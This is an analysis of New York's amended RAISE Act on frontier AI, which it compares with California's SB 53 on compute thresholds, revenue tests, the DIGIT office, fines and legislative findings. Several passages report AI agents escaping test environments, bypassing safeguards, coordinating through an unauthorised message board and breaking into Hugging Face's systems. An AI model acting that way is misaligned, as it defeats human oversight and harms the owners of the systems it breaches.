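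After the Hugging Face incident, California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* (2026). A subpoena can produce more detail than a short incident report, but officials need to know about an incident before they can ask about it.

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). In November, California published recommendations to expand incident reporting and have the state, rather than companies, set baseline safety standards. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) cites "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped their test environments. If lawmakers adopt the recommendations, California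 will move away from letting companies set their own standards just as New York's version of that approach takes effect.

New York may be able to close the reporting gap without a new law. The amended act lets New York's office consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that would improve safety and transparency, whereas SB 53 lets California's Office of Emergency Services make rules only to recognise federal reporting standards. The office in New York could try to require reports of stolen weights and escaped tests even when nobody gets hurt. A developer might sue, arguing that an agency cannot add to the lawmakers' list of reportable incidents.

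## Whom does the amended act cover, and how is it enforced?

The amended act covers any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations. Its heavier duties apply only if the company's corporate group took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will run the law, and the attorney general can sue for fines that are small for companies of this size. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the models it had released that year fell below the 10^26 threshold, which is a more basic problem for the law than the small fines.

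### From the cost of computing to revenue

The bill as passed covered companies based on what they spent. In the text that AGORA reproduces, a frontier model was one that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing to train. A large developer was one that had spent more than $100 million in total on training such models. Developers had to calculate the cost from average American cloud prices, so a company that owned its chips couldn't claim a lower cost.

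The bill also covered some distilled models, which developers usually train on a larger model's answers to many prompts. Such a model costs less to run and can be nearly as capable. The bill defined distillation as "any supervised learning technique" that uses a larger model or its output to train a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities". The introduced bill, as published by the New York State Assembly, covered every model distilled from a frontier model, while the passed bill covered only those whose computing cost more than $5 million.

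The distillation clause mattered most for the biggest companies. A company that had already spent more than $100 million training frontier models would also have had to apply the bill's safeguards to its own distilled models and keep test records for them.

| Question | Passed bill | Amended act |
|---|---|---|
| How much computing makes a frontier model? | More than 10^26 operations, costing more than $100 million | More than 10^26 operations, at any cost |
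| Do distilled models count? | Yes, if the computing cost more than $5 million | Only if they pass 10^26 operations themselves |
| Who has the main duties? | Companies that have spent more than $100 million on training frontier models | Frontier developers whose group had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year |
| What if a company buys all rights to a model? | The buyer takes over the seller's duties | No such rule |
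| Which academic research is exempt? | That of any accredited university | That of accredited universities in New York, plus the Empire AI consortium |

The amendments adopted the new thresholds along with the rest of SB 53's definitions, mainly because Hochul had complained that the passed bill lacked specificity. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes alignment with California as the answer to her concerns. Her complaint had some merit on coverage, because a company under the passed bill had to estimate market prices and decide which of its training runs was the "final" one, whereas its revenue is in its accounts. A revenue test also protects small companies, which Jack Clark and the trade groups had said they were worried about.

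The obvious objection is that a developer's revenue is a poor guide to how dangerous its models are. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon is just as dangerous if its developer has few customers. The act also still relies on each developer's own count of operations, so the change removed only one of the two uncertain numbers. Ziosi lists which companies to cover among the choices California still has to make as it puts SB 53 into practice.

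### Which companies move in or out?

The amended act adds up the revenues of all companies under common control when determining whether a laboratory is a "large frontier developer". Suppose two laboratories each raise $3 billion, train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and sell nothing. If one belongs to a large retailer, it is a large frontier developer from the start. The other, which is independent, is not, even if a large technology company owns a fifth of its shares, as long as that stake doesn't confer control. The passed bill would have treated the two alike because both had spent heavily on computing.

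The independent laboratory still has some duties as a "frontier developer". Under the text published by the New York State Senate, it must report critical safety incidents and must not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk. With each new frontier model, it must publish a short report on matters such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. It doesn't have to write a safety framework, summarise its risk assessments, register with the state or help pay for the new office.

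A smaller frontier developer also faces no fine under the act, because the penalty section applies only "where a large frontier developer" breaks one of the listed duties. A startup that concealed a deadly incident would break the law, but the attorney general would need another statute to punish it.

A fast-growing company can also be temporarily exempt from the heavier duties because the test uses revenue from the preceding calendar year. A developer whose revenue rose from $300 million in 2026 to $5 billion in 2027 would not face those duties until January 2028.

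As computing gets cheaper, the amended act covers some companies that the passed bill would have left out. A good chip of the mid-2020s needs about 69 million hours to do 10^26 operations, so a training run of exactly that size costs $100 million when an hour on the chip costs $1.44. At lower prices, or with chips that do more for the same money, the run would have fallen outside the passed bill, but the amended act would still cover it.

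### Most Claude models may fall below the line

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published by Anthropic on 4 December 2026, the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. backslashN (2026), writing on the forum LessWrong, quotes him as adding that many used "considerably less".

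Kaplan's disclosure suggests that even before the law took effect, capable models were falling below its fixed threshold, as the AI Alliance had warned they would. California's SB 53 uses the same threshold, so it has the same problem.

No court has applied the amended act yet, so what follows about its effect on Anthropic is inference from the wording.

Anthropic is probably still covered. A company becomes a frontier developer once it "has trained, or initiated the training of" a single model using more than 10^26 operations, whether or not it releases that model. Kaplan wrote "most", which leaves room for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the LessWrong thread, guesses that the company's largest models, Mythos and Fable, exceeded the threshold. If he is right, Anthropic must publish a framework, register and pay its share of the office's costs.

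But several other duties attach to each model, and for a Claude model below the line they would disappear:

- Anthropic would not have to publish a transparency report when it released the model.
- Its framework would not have to cover the model, because the act requires a framework only for "frontier models".
- If the model escaped Anthropic's control and somebody died, the company would not have to report the incident, because the reporting duty also covers only frontier models.

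Anthropic would probably still publish a system card and report the death voluntarily. But the sponsors argued for the act because companies can abandon voluntary precautions.

The act would not cover a developer with no model above the compute threshold, even one with $50 billion in revenue. The companies with the largest budgets are unlikely to be exempt soon, because a model counts once training has started if its developer plans to exceed the threshold. Nesov expects Anthropic's next very large model to take about 1.5 × 10^27 operations, fifteen times the threshold.

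#### Does later training bring a model back in?

Because the act counts later training too, a model can cross the threshold after its release. Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10^25 operations to train a model and another 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning before releasing it. The total is 9 × 10^25, so it is not a frontier model and the act does not cover it. Six months later the developer uses another 1.5 × 10^25 operations to improve the model and releases the result under a new version number. That brings the total to 1.05 × 10^26, which makes the new version a frontier model.

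This rule could bring some later versions of Claude under the act, but probably not the models Kaplan described. According to backslashN, a clarification on X said that the figure already included training after the first run. Still, Anthropic may not count training exactly as a New York court would. In reinforcement learning, for example, the model produces huge numbers of attempted answers, which the developer then scores. A company might argue that producing the answers is use of the model, and that only adjusting its weights is training. The act doesn't address this.

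It also counts every operation equally, regardless of precision. Chips can do arithmetic much faster with shorter, less precise numbers. Nesov puts the speed difference between two common formats at about twofold on older chips and 4.4-fold on Nvidia's newest design. Two companies could therefore spend the same amount on the same chips, and only the one using less precise numbers would cross the threshold.

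Distillation is another gap in the amended act's coverage. If a developer trains a small model from scratch on a large model's answers, then under the act's plain wording the compute used to train the large model doesn't count toward the small model's total. Nesov speculates that Claude Opus 4.8, a 2026 model, may have been partly distilled from Mythos. If so, the passed bill might have covered Opus 4.8 through its distillation clause, while the amended act would cover it only if its own training compute exceeded 10^26 operations.

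#### Who would know?

Outsiders can't easily tell which models exceed the computing threshold. Nesov estimated that the Opus 4 models took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, which would have made them frontier models, but he lowered the estimate after Kaplan's disclosure. The introduced bill would have required companies to report their training costs to the attorney general each year. The amended act doesn't require this, and its transparency reports don't have to mention computing.

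The new office could probably fix this itself. A developer's registration must contain "all the information required by the office", so the office could ask for the number of operations used to train each model. The office may also make rules to implement the act, but lawmakers would have to change the threshold, because the act applies only to frontier models and defines them by the figure of 10^26 operations. The office can recommend that change in its annual report.

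The simplest change would be to lower the compute threshold. An Anthropic-drafted federal bill circulating in October 2026 set it at 10^25, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). The technology investor David Sacks objected that this would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". His objection would be weaker in New York, where the revenue test would still exempt startups from the heavier duties. They would have the modest burden of publishing short reports and disclosing serious incidents.

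Lawmakers could instead measure what a model can do. Kaplan's essay was mainly about one such measure, pretraining loss, which reflects how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that companies use it to set common limits on how fast they advance. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool but saw drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Loss also doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, where models learn much of their skill at science and coding, so a law that relied on loss alone would miss some of what the operation count includes.

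### The office in the Department of Financial Services

The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new unit in the department that regulates New York's banks and insurers, is responsible for administering the act. Spangler reported that Hochul announced the office's first full-time hire on 21 September 2026, a little over three months before the law was due to take effect.

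DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), and large developers must register by 1 January 2027. Without a current registration, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. The act gives the office no power to refuse registration because a model is dangerous. The company files a statement, pays its share of the costs and renews the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes.

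The statement must give the company's names, its addresses and three contacts. A privately held company must also list everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did so in the past five years. A publicly traded company has to name only owners of 50% or more, so many of these companies will have nobody to name. DIGIT will publish a list of registered developers.

After a hearing, the office can fine an unregistered company $1,000 a day and make it pay any charges it owes. A company that stayed off the register for a full year could be fined $365,000. The attorney general might also argue that the missing statement is a document the company failed to "transmit", which would expose it to the larger fines. The drafting is careless, because the daily fine applies to anyone who operates a "large frontier model", a term the act never defines. A court would probably take it to mean a frontier model belonging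 to a large frontier developer.

Large developers pay for all of this through "pro rata shares" of the department's costs, although the act doesn't say whether the shares depend on revenue, number of models or something else. The introduced bill set aside no money for enforcement, so the charge is an improvement, and it should make the office less vulnerable to state budget cuts.

Davis Wright Tremaine calls the department's rulemaking and enforcement authority "broad". Besides writing rules to implement the act, DIGIT may consider requiring more information after an incident, or requiring companies to submit their frameworks, which they otherwise only have to publish. This power could matter a good deal because rules can change faster than statutes. But a rule must "facilitate safety and transparency", and that wording supports demands for information much better than it would, for example,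 a minimum standard for safeguards.

#### What stays secret

Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents to DIGIT. The office must review reports from developers, but it can choose whether to review those from the public. New York's freedom of information law doesn't cover any of these reports, and only authorised staff may see the summaries of risks from internal use.

There are good reasons to keep the reports secret. A report might describe a weakness that criminals could exploit before the company fixed it, and companies write more frankly when rivals won't read what they write. But secrecy also prevents journalists and researchers from checking whether the office responds well to what it learns.

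From 1 January 2028, DIGIT must produce an annual report with anonymised totals of the incidents it has reviewed. The act doesn't require DIGIT to publish this report, but nothing exempts it from the freedom of information law, so a member of the public could probably obtain a copy. The totals may be very small, because only a handful of companies are on the register and the definition of a reportable incident is narrow. DIGIT might then have to leave out most of the useful detail to avoid identifying the company involved.

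### What the attorney general can do

The law firm Davis Polk describes enforcement as divided between the DFS office and the attorney general. DIGIT handles registration and unpaid charges, while the attorney general, Letitia James, can sue a large developer that:

- fails to publish or send a required document;
- makes a false or misleading statement that the act prohibits;
- fails to report an incident;
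- fails to follow its own framework.

As under the passed bill, private citizens cannot sue, and a developer can argue in court that someone else was responsible for the harm.

On 17 November 2026, James announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency Unit (ASSET), which will pursue violations of the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws. EconoTimes reports that she chose Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in her office's Economic Justice Division, to lead it, and that hiring was under way. According to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026), the unit will also investigate potential harms and help develop policy.

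ASSET will know less than it would have under the passed bill, which required companies to send incident reports directly to the attorney general. Those reports now go to DIGIT, which only has to "consider" passing them on. James's lawyers can read the published frameworks and system cards, but they will often need a tip from an employee or help from DIGIT to learn that a company skipped a promised test. The audits in a proposed successor to the act could change that. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) reports that the proposal would require the auditors to be independent and licensed by the state. They could also check a company's count of operations.

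The passed bill also let the attorney general seek an injunction, but lawmakers removed that power, and the amended act's penalty section provides only for monetary penalties. The act preserves remedies under other laws, and New York's Executive Law lets the attorney general seek an injunction against repeated illegality in business, but that route is less direct.

### How large are the fines?

The maximum penalty for a company that had spent a lot on computing fell at each stage. The introduced bill capped penalties at 5% of computing cost for a first violation and 15% for a later one, which is $50 million and $150 million for a company that had spent $1 billion. The table compares these limits with those in the other texts and shows the maximum for a later violation as a share of annual revenue.

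| Text | First violation | Later violation | Share of $500 million | Share of $50 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introduced bill, on $1 billion of computing | $50 million | $150 million | 30% | 0.3% |
| Passed bill | $10 million | $30 million | 6% | 0.06% |
| Amended act | $1 million | $3 million | 0.6% | 0.006% |
| SB 53 | $1 million | $1 million | 0.2% | 0.002% |

The amended act's maximum fines for that company are a fiftieth of those in the introduced bill. For any company, they are a tenth of those in the passed bill. New York's maximum for a first violation is the same as California's, but its maximum for a later violation is three times as high, at $3 million. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in that amount in about half an hour.

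These maximums apply to each violation, so ten violations could bring fines of up to $28 million if the first counted as a "first violation" and the other nine as "subsequent" ones. The act doesn't say whether violations in the same lawsuit count that way, or whether a court must have ruled on the first before the higher maximum applies. Even on the reading that favours the state, the attorney general would have to prove 168 violations before the fines could reach 1% of $50 billion.

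The size of the fine matters in Bores's example of a company that skips a safety test to catch up with its rivals. Suppose skipping the test gets a new model to market a month sooner, and the model will bring in 1% of the company's $50 billion annual revenue, or about $42 million a month. A $3 million fine wouldn't change the company's decision, even if it were certain to be caught. The passed bill's $30 million fine wouldn't have either, although that bill's ban on unsafe releases, backed by an injunction, might have. The introduced bill's $50 million fine would have been just enough to outweigh the extra revenue.

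Companies have reasons to obey besides the fine. A lawsuit by the state would embarrass a company that sells itself as careful, and it could force managers to hand over emails explaining why they skipped the test. If the model later hurt someone, the victim's lawyers could use those emails in a separate claim for damages, which the act does not prevent. These risks will probably worry a large developer more than the fine does, but they depend on the attorney general finding out about the violation and deciding to sue.

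## What reasons does the amended act give for itself?

The passed bill contained no statement of why New York needed it. The amended act opens with ten legislative findings, in which lawmakers argue mainly that the public and the government know too little about frontier AI. Almost all of the wording comes from California's SB 53. The New York findings mention catastrophic risk but not extinction, which Bores had stressed in his 2025 memorandum, and they cite no evidence.

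### What findings do

Findings are statements, usually at the start of a bill, in which lawmakers set out the facts they believe and their purpose. They don't impose duties. In the tenth finding, for example, lawmakers say that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", but the attorney general can't sue a company under the act for being careless, because the penalty section covers only particular failures, such as not reporting an incident.

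Legislators vote on an act's findings, but not on a sponsor's memorandum. In *Delmar Box*, the court said that other legislators may not have known about the sponsor's explanation, an objection that doesn't apply to findings. The findings therefore carry more weight than any memorandum that Bores or Gounardes filed with the second bill, though neither can override the act's plain wording.

The findings are easy to miss because they form section 1 of the chapter amendment, while the RAISE Act's article in the General Business Law comes from section 2 and begins with definitions.

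The findings may matter most when DIGIT writes rules to implement the act. The act lets DIGIT consider extra reporting requirements "consistent with the underlying purpose of this article". The article never states that purpose, so a court would probably look for it in the findings.

If a company challenged a DIGIT rule on reporting stolen model weights, for example, the office could cite the ninth finding, which calls for authorities to learn promptly of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety". Stolen weights are an emerging risk long before anyone is injured. The findings would help much less in defending a minimum standard for safeguards, because the only intent lawmakers declare is "to create more transparency".

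Findings can also help a state defend a law in court. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the US Supreme Court ruled against a Californian law that made pregnancy centres post certain notices. It wrote that a compulsory disclosure must remedy a harm that is "potentially real not purely hypothetical". If a company challenged the RAISE Act as compelled speech, a judge might ask what harm New York's lawmakers had in mind and how they knew about it. The findings describe the harm in general terms but don't explain how lawmakers knew about it. The state could still present evidence in court.

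### Ten findings out of California's sixteen

Governor Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's drafters followed SB 53 closely. The table compares the findings in the chapter amendment, as published by the New York State Assembly, with those in AGORA's copy of SB 53.

| New York finding | Source in SB 53 | What changed |
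|---|---|---|
| 1. New York leads the world in AI, through its companies and universities | (a) | The name of the state |
| 2. AI could bring advances in medicine, wildfire forecasting and climate modelling | (b) | The name of the state, and "climate science" became "climate modeling" |
| 3. With good evidence, policymakers can protect consumers, use industry's expertise and recognise good safety practices | (e) | No mention of aligning incentives |
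| 4. The public would trust AI more if it knew more about what frontier models can do | (f) | Nothing |
| 5. Transparency can also improve accountability, competition and trust | (g) | Nothing |
| 6. Incident reports help people understand and monitor AI after its release | (i) | "Understanding" added |
| 7. There is concern that advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks unless developers are careful | (j) | Examples of the risks removed |
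| 8. Major developers already publish safety frameworks, but disclosure is uneven and must be mandatory | (l) | "Reporting" became "information" and "disclosures" |
| 9. The government needs prompt reports of critical safety incidents | (m) | "Assess, and respond" removed |
| 10. The aim is more transparency, and safety depends partly on developers' care | (p) | "But" became "and" |

None of the ten is new. The second example of AI's benefits is wildfire forecasting, which suggests that the wording was borrowed. New York does have wildfires, but a drafter in Albany starting from scratch probably would not have listed forecasting them second.

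Six of the findings in California's law have no counterpart in New York's. One is that whistleblower protections are a key instrument of transparency, which would have been out of place in New York's act because it has no such protections. Another is that lawmakers should balance AI's benefits against its risks.

Two more passages concerned the law's reach. California's lawmakers wrote that legislation should "track the frontier" without burdening smaller companies that are behind it. They added that these companies' models might one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation. Both passages would now be useful in New York, where most of the Claude models released in 2026 seem to fall below the act's computing threshold, even though some advanced the frontier. A critic in California can say that this defeats a stated purpose of the law. New York's lawmakers copied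 the threshold but not this purpose, so a critic there would have to rely on more general language about transparency.

Only the last two cited any evidence. They referred to the Californian expert report by Bommasani and colleagues and to testimony at legislative hearings. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes how Scott Wiener amended SB 53 to incorporate the report's findings a month after the final version of the report came out. New York's text therefore reflects some of the report's thinking but omits the reference to it.

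Lawmakers removed the references to a Californian governor's report and Californian hearings, which was natural for a New York law, but put nothing in their place. The sponsors could have used the International AI Safety Report, which they cited on hacking, biological attacks and loss of control in the New York State Senate's announcement of the signing on 19 December 2025. Eighteen days later, Bores introduced a bill whose findings mentioned none of these three risks.

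### "There is concern"

The seventh finding is the only one that explains why frontier AI might need a special law. California's version ends with examples of the danger, "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking, biological attacks, and loss of control", which New York's omits. The act's definition of catastrophic risk covers these examples in substance, so the cut does not narrow the law, but it leaves the findings without a concrete example of what might go wrong.

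The remaining sentence is very cautious. Lawmakers declare that "there is concern" that advanced systems "could have capabilities" that pose catastrophic risks, and only if developers fail to take reasonable precautions. They don't say who is concerned or how likely the harm is. Strictly, their finding is about opinion, and it would be true even if the concern were unfounded.

This wording has some merit because experts disagree about these risks, as the international report acknowledged and the sponsors' press releases did not. If lawmakers had said that a catastrophe was likely, they would have claimed more than they knew. But they could have been just as cautious and more informative by writing, for example, that developers had found in their own tests that models were approaching the ability to help novices make biological weapons.

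In the eighth finding, lawmakers concede that the major developers already publish frameworks voluntarily, but object that "not all developers" provide information that is "consistent and sufficient". Bores had made a related argument, though he worried more that companies would drop their precautions under competitive pressure. The finding is about how disclosure currently varies among developers, and it names no company whose disclosures fall short.

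Lawmakers could have cited OpenAI's change of risk scale between two system cards in 2025, or the Carnegie Endowment's point that no major developer was publishing risk assessments for internal models.

The act only partly solves the problem that lawmakers identified. They wrote that disclosures must be "mandatory, standardized, and objective". The duties are mandatory, and they are standardised in that every large developer must cover the same ten subjects. But each company chooses its own tests and thresholds, so two frameworks could still be impossible to compare. The disclosures are also hard to call objective, because each company reports on itself and no auditor has to check what it writes. DIGIT could help by prescribing a common format, and the lawmakers' finding would be its best justification for doing so.

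The complaint about "not all developers" also fits poorly with the revenue test. A developer outside the leading group may be the most likely to publish too little, but it doesn't have to write a framework if its revenue is $500 million or less.

Smaller edits make the findings less ambitious than California's. SB 53 described incident reports as enabling the government to "monitor, assess, and respond effectively", while New York's lawmakers kept only the reference to monitoring. They may just have wanted a shorter sentence, but the change suits an office that can collect reports and has little power to act on them.

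The other edit changes "but" to "and". California's lawmakers said they intended to create more transparency, "but" that collective safety would depend in part on developers taking due care. They were admitting that disclosure alone wouldn't keep people safe. The amended sentence still mentions due care but no longer contrasts it with transparency.

### How the sponsors explained the rewrite

The Senate passed the second bill on 28 January 2026 by 58 votes to 1. The New York State Senate's transcript records no debate or explanation of any vote, so it would not help a court determine what senators thought the findings meant. The clerk read the bill's title and last section and called the roll, as with several other chapter amendments that afternoon. The one opponent, Senator Walczyk, also cast the only vote against five other bills on the same calendar, so his vote reveals little about his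 views on AI.

The New York State Assembly's *A09449 Summary* gives equally little explanation. It describes a bill that "implements transparency requirements" and sets up an office for "oversite", but mentions no danger. The bill's formal title also changed, from the "training and use" of frontier models in the passed bill to "transparency and safety requirements" for their developers in the second bill.

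Gounardes and Bores had made their public case for the deal when Hochul signed the first bill. Their press release that day did not mention the ban on deploying dangerous models, which they had given up, so it explained why the new text was better than SB 53 but not why it was better than their own bill. Hochul's complaint about vagueness concerned the drafting, and it doesn't explain why the stated purpose of a law meant to prevent disasters should now be to create transparency.

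### Extinction or missing information?

Before Bores introduced the bill, he told Pluribus News that it was "focused on the same problem" as California's vetoed SB 1047, namely catastrophic harm. His memorandum then cited a chance of extinction as a reason for the bill, whereas the amended act's findings cite gaps in information.

The newer argument is in some respects a sounder case for a disclosure law. The weakest point of Bores's case was that it depended on how much his four duties would reduce the danger. If the problem is that outsiders lack information, making companies publish accurate information helps directly, and nobody has to estimate how many disasters it will prevent. The newer claim is also easier to check than an unobservable 10% chance of extinction, because anyone can compare several companies' frameworks to see whether they cover the same things.

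The argument also justifies about as much as the law requires, whereas a 10% risk of extinction would justify much stronger measures. A legislator who thought the danger was probably exaggerated could still vote for the findings, because disclosure is a fairly undemanding way to find out whether it is.

However, missing information is a reason for a law only if the information matters. The public knows little about most companies' internal research, and New York doesn't make them all publish it. Frontier developers are different because their models could help to kill a lot of people. Without that possibility, an appeal to trust, competition and accountability would support disclosure about bias or job losses at least as well, and the act requires neither.

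The act's design also makes more sense as protection against disaster than as a way to build public trust. Exempting incident reports from the freedom of information law would be strange if the main aim were public trust, but it is easier to defend if the aim is to warn officials. The 24-hour deadline for reporting incidents that put lives in imminent danger is meant to help save those lives and has little to do with informing consumers.

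Lawmakers could have made a better case by joining the two arguments. Some well-informed people think these systems could cause a catastrophe, others disagree, and the companies hold much of the evidence that could settle the matter, so the government should make them share it. This argument doesn't depend on Bores's 10%, and it explains why the law singles out frontier AI. The findings include most of it, but lawmakers gave the danger only one hedged sentence and never connected it to the disagreement among experts.

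### The sponsors' call for a pacing agreement

The sponsors were still worried about the danger. In 2026 Bores, Wiener and Daniel Didech, who sponsored the Illinois law in that state's House, called on the leading AI companies to agree to pace the development of more powerful models until safety research caught up. The California State Senate's *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact* also lists Gounardes and the Illinois senator Mary Edly-Allen as signatories.

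The lawmakers proposed a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework", which the companies would negotiate together and outside parties would verify. They stressed that it would not replace state, federal or international action, but argued that companies should act at once while governments caught up.

The lawmakers were responding to reports that OpenAI's agents had bypassed safeguards, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and broken into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI was also introducing GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. The lawmakers called the agents' behaviour "a warning shot to us all" and wrote that much of the country's digital infrastructure would be at risk if researchers couldn't reliably stop models from going rogue.

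This demand is much stronger than anything in the RAISE Act, including the version Bores first introduced. It is closer to the 2023 letter he had cited, which called for a pause, and it suits a fear of catastrophe better than a duty to publish a plan does. It also addresses the competitive pressure he described in 2025, because a company has less reason to skip a safety test if its rivals have agreed to slow down too.

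An obvious weakness of the proposal is that companies would have to agree to it. Outside verification would make this agreement stronger than the voluntary commitments that had disappointed Bores, but a company could still refuse to join, or could leave when it fell behind. Competitors that agree to slow their products may also risk antitrust claims, so they would probably want the government's approval first.

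The break-in at Hugging Face also raises a problem for the ninth finding, in which lawmakers wrote that timely reports let the government monitor dangerous abilities as they emerge. The break-in prompted the sponsors' appeal but did not meet California's threshold for a report, and New York adopted the same definition.
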